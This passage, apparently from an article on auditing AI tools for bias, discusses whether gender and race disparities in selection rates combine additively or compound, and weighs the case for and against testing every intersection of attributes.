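| Black | 42.5% | 35% | 38.75% |
| Both races together | 46.25% | 38.75% | 42.5% |

The interaction between gender and race is zero. The selection rate for women is 84% of the rate for men, and the rate for Black applicants is 84% of the rate for white applicants, so the tool passes the 80% rule for both gender and race. But the rate for Black women is only 70% of the rate for white men. An auditor who found no interaction and then stopped reporting results for combined groups would miss this disparity.

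After a null result, auditors can use the single-axis gaps to predict results for combined groups, but they still have to add up the gaps and decide whether the total is acceptable. A null result is therefore not a reason to leave combined groups out of an audit.

### The case against testing every combination

Critics of these tests can reasonably reply that unsupported claims of compounding also do harm. In Rahul and colleagues' artificial data, one rule mistook additive effects for compounding in 66 of 738 pairs of attributes. A developer who believed such results would spend time searching for stereotypes specific to dozens of combined groups, when reducing a few single-axis gaps would have helped more people.

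Attempts to correct a disparity can also create a new one. In *Automating inequality?*, models instructed to favour women raised women's ratings by more than 20% regardless of occupation, as Carrasco Farré notes in SMC España. The original disadvantage was about 2.7%, and only in some occupations. An employer who relied on a false finding to give a similar instruction for a combined group might put everyone else at a much larger disadvantage than the one it meant to remove.

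There is also reason to expect most interactions to be small. In health research, additive effects usually explain 60 to 95% of the variation between combined groups, and Rahul and colleagues' own method flagged only 3% of pairs in real model answers. If an interaction would change an applicant's score by a tenth of a point, it is probably not worth running thousands of scenarios to prove that it exists. On this view, auditors should assume that effects are additive unless they have a specific reason not to.

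Testing every combination of gender, race, age and religion is more practical with prompts than with records of people. Filling 350 scenarios with all 120 combinations from the earlier example would take 42,000 responses, far fewer than the nearly one million summaries in *Bias in the Tails*. Writing the scenarios takes more work, but the auditor can reuse them for every combination.

The argument from multiple testing is harder to answer, because an auditor can easily collect enough responses to run hundreds of tests and report the most striking result. Auditors can limit this problem by choosing a few interactions in advance, for groups with a documented stereotype or a history of complaints, and treating all other tests as exploratory. The chosen tests are worth running even when the single-axis gaps are small, because subgroups can be treated differently when both gaps are zero, as in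 the example of fairness gerrymandering.
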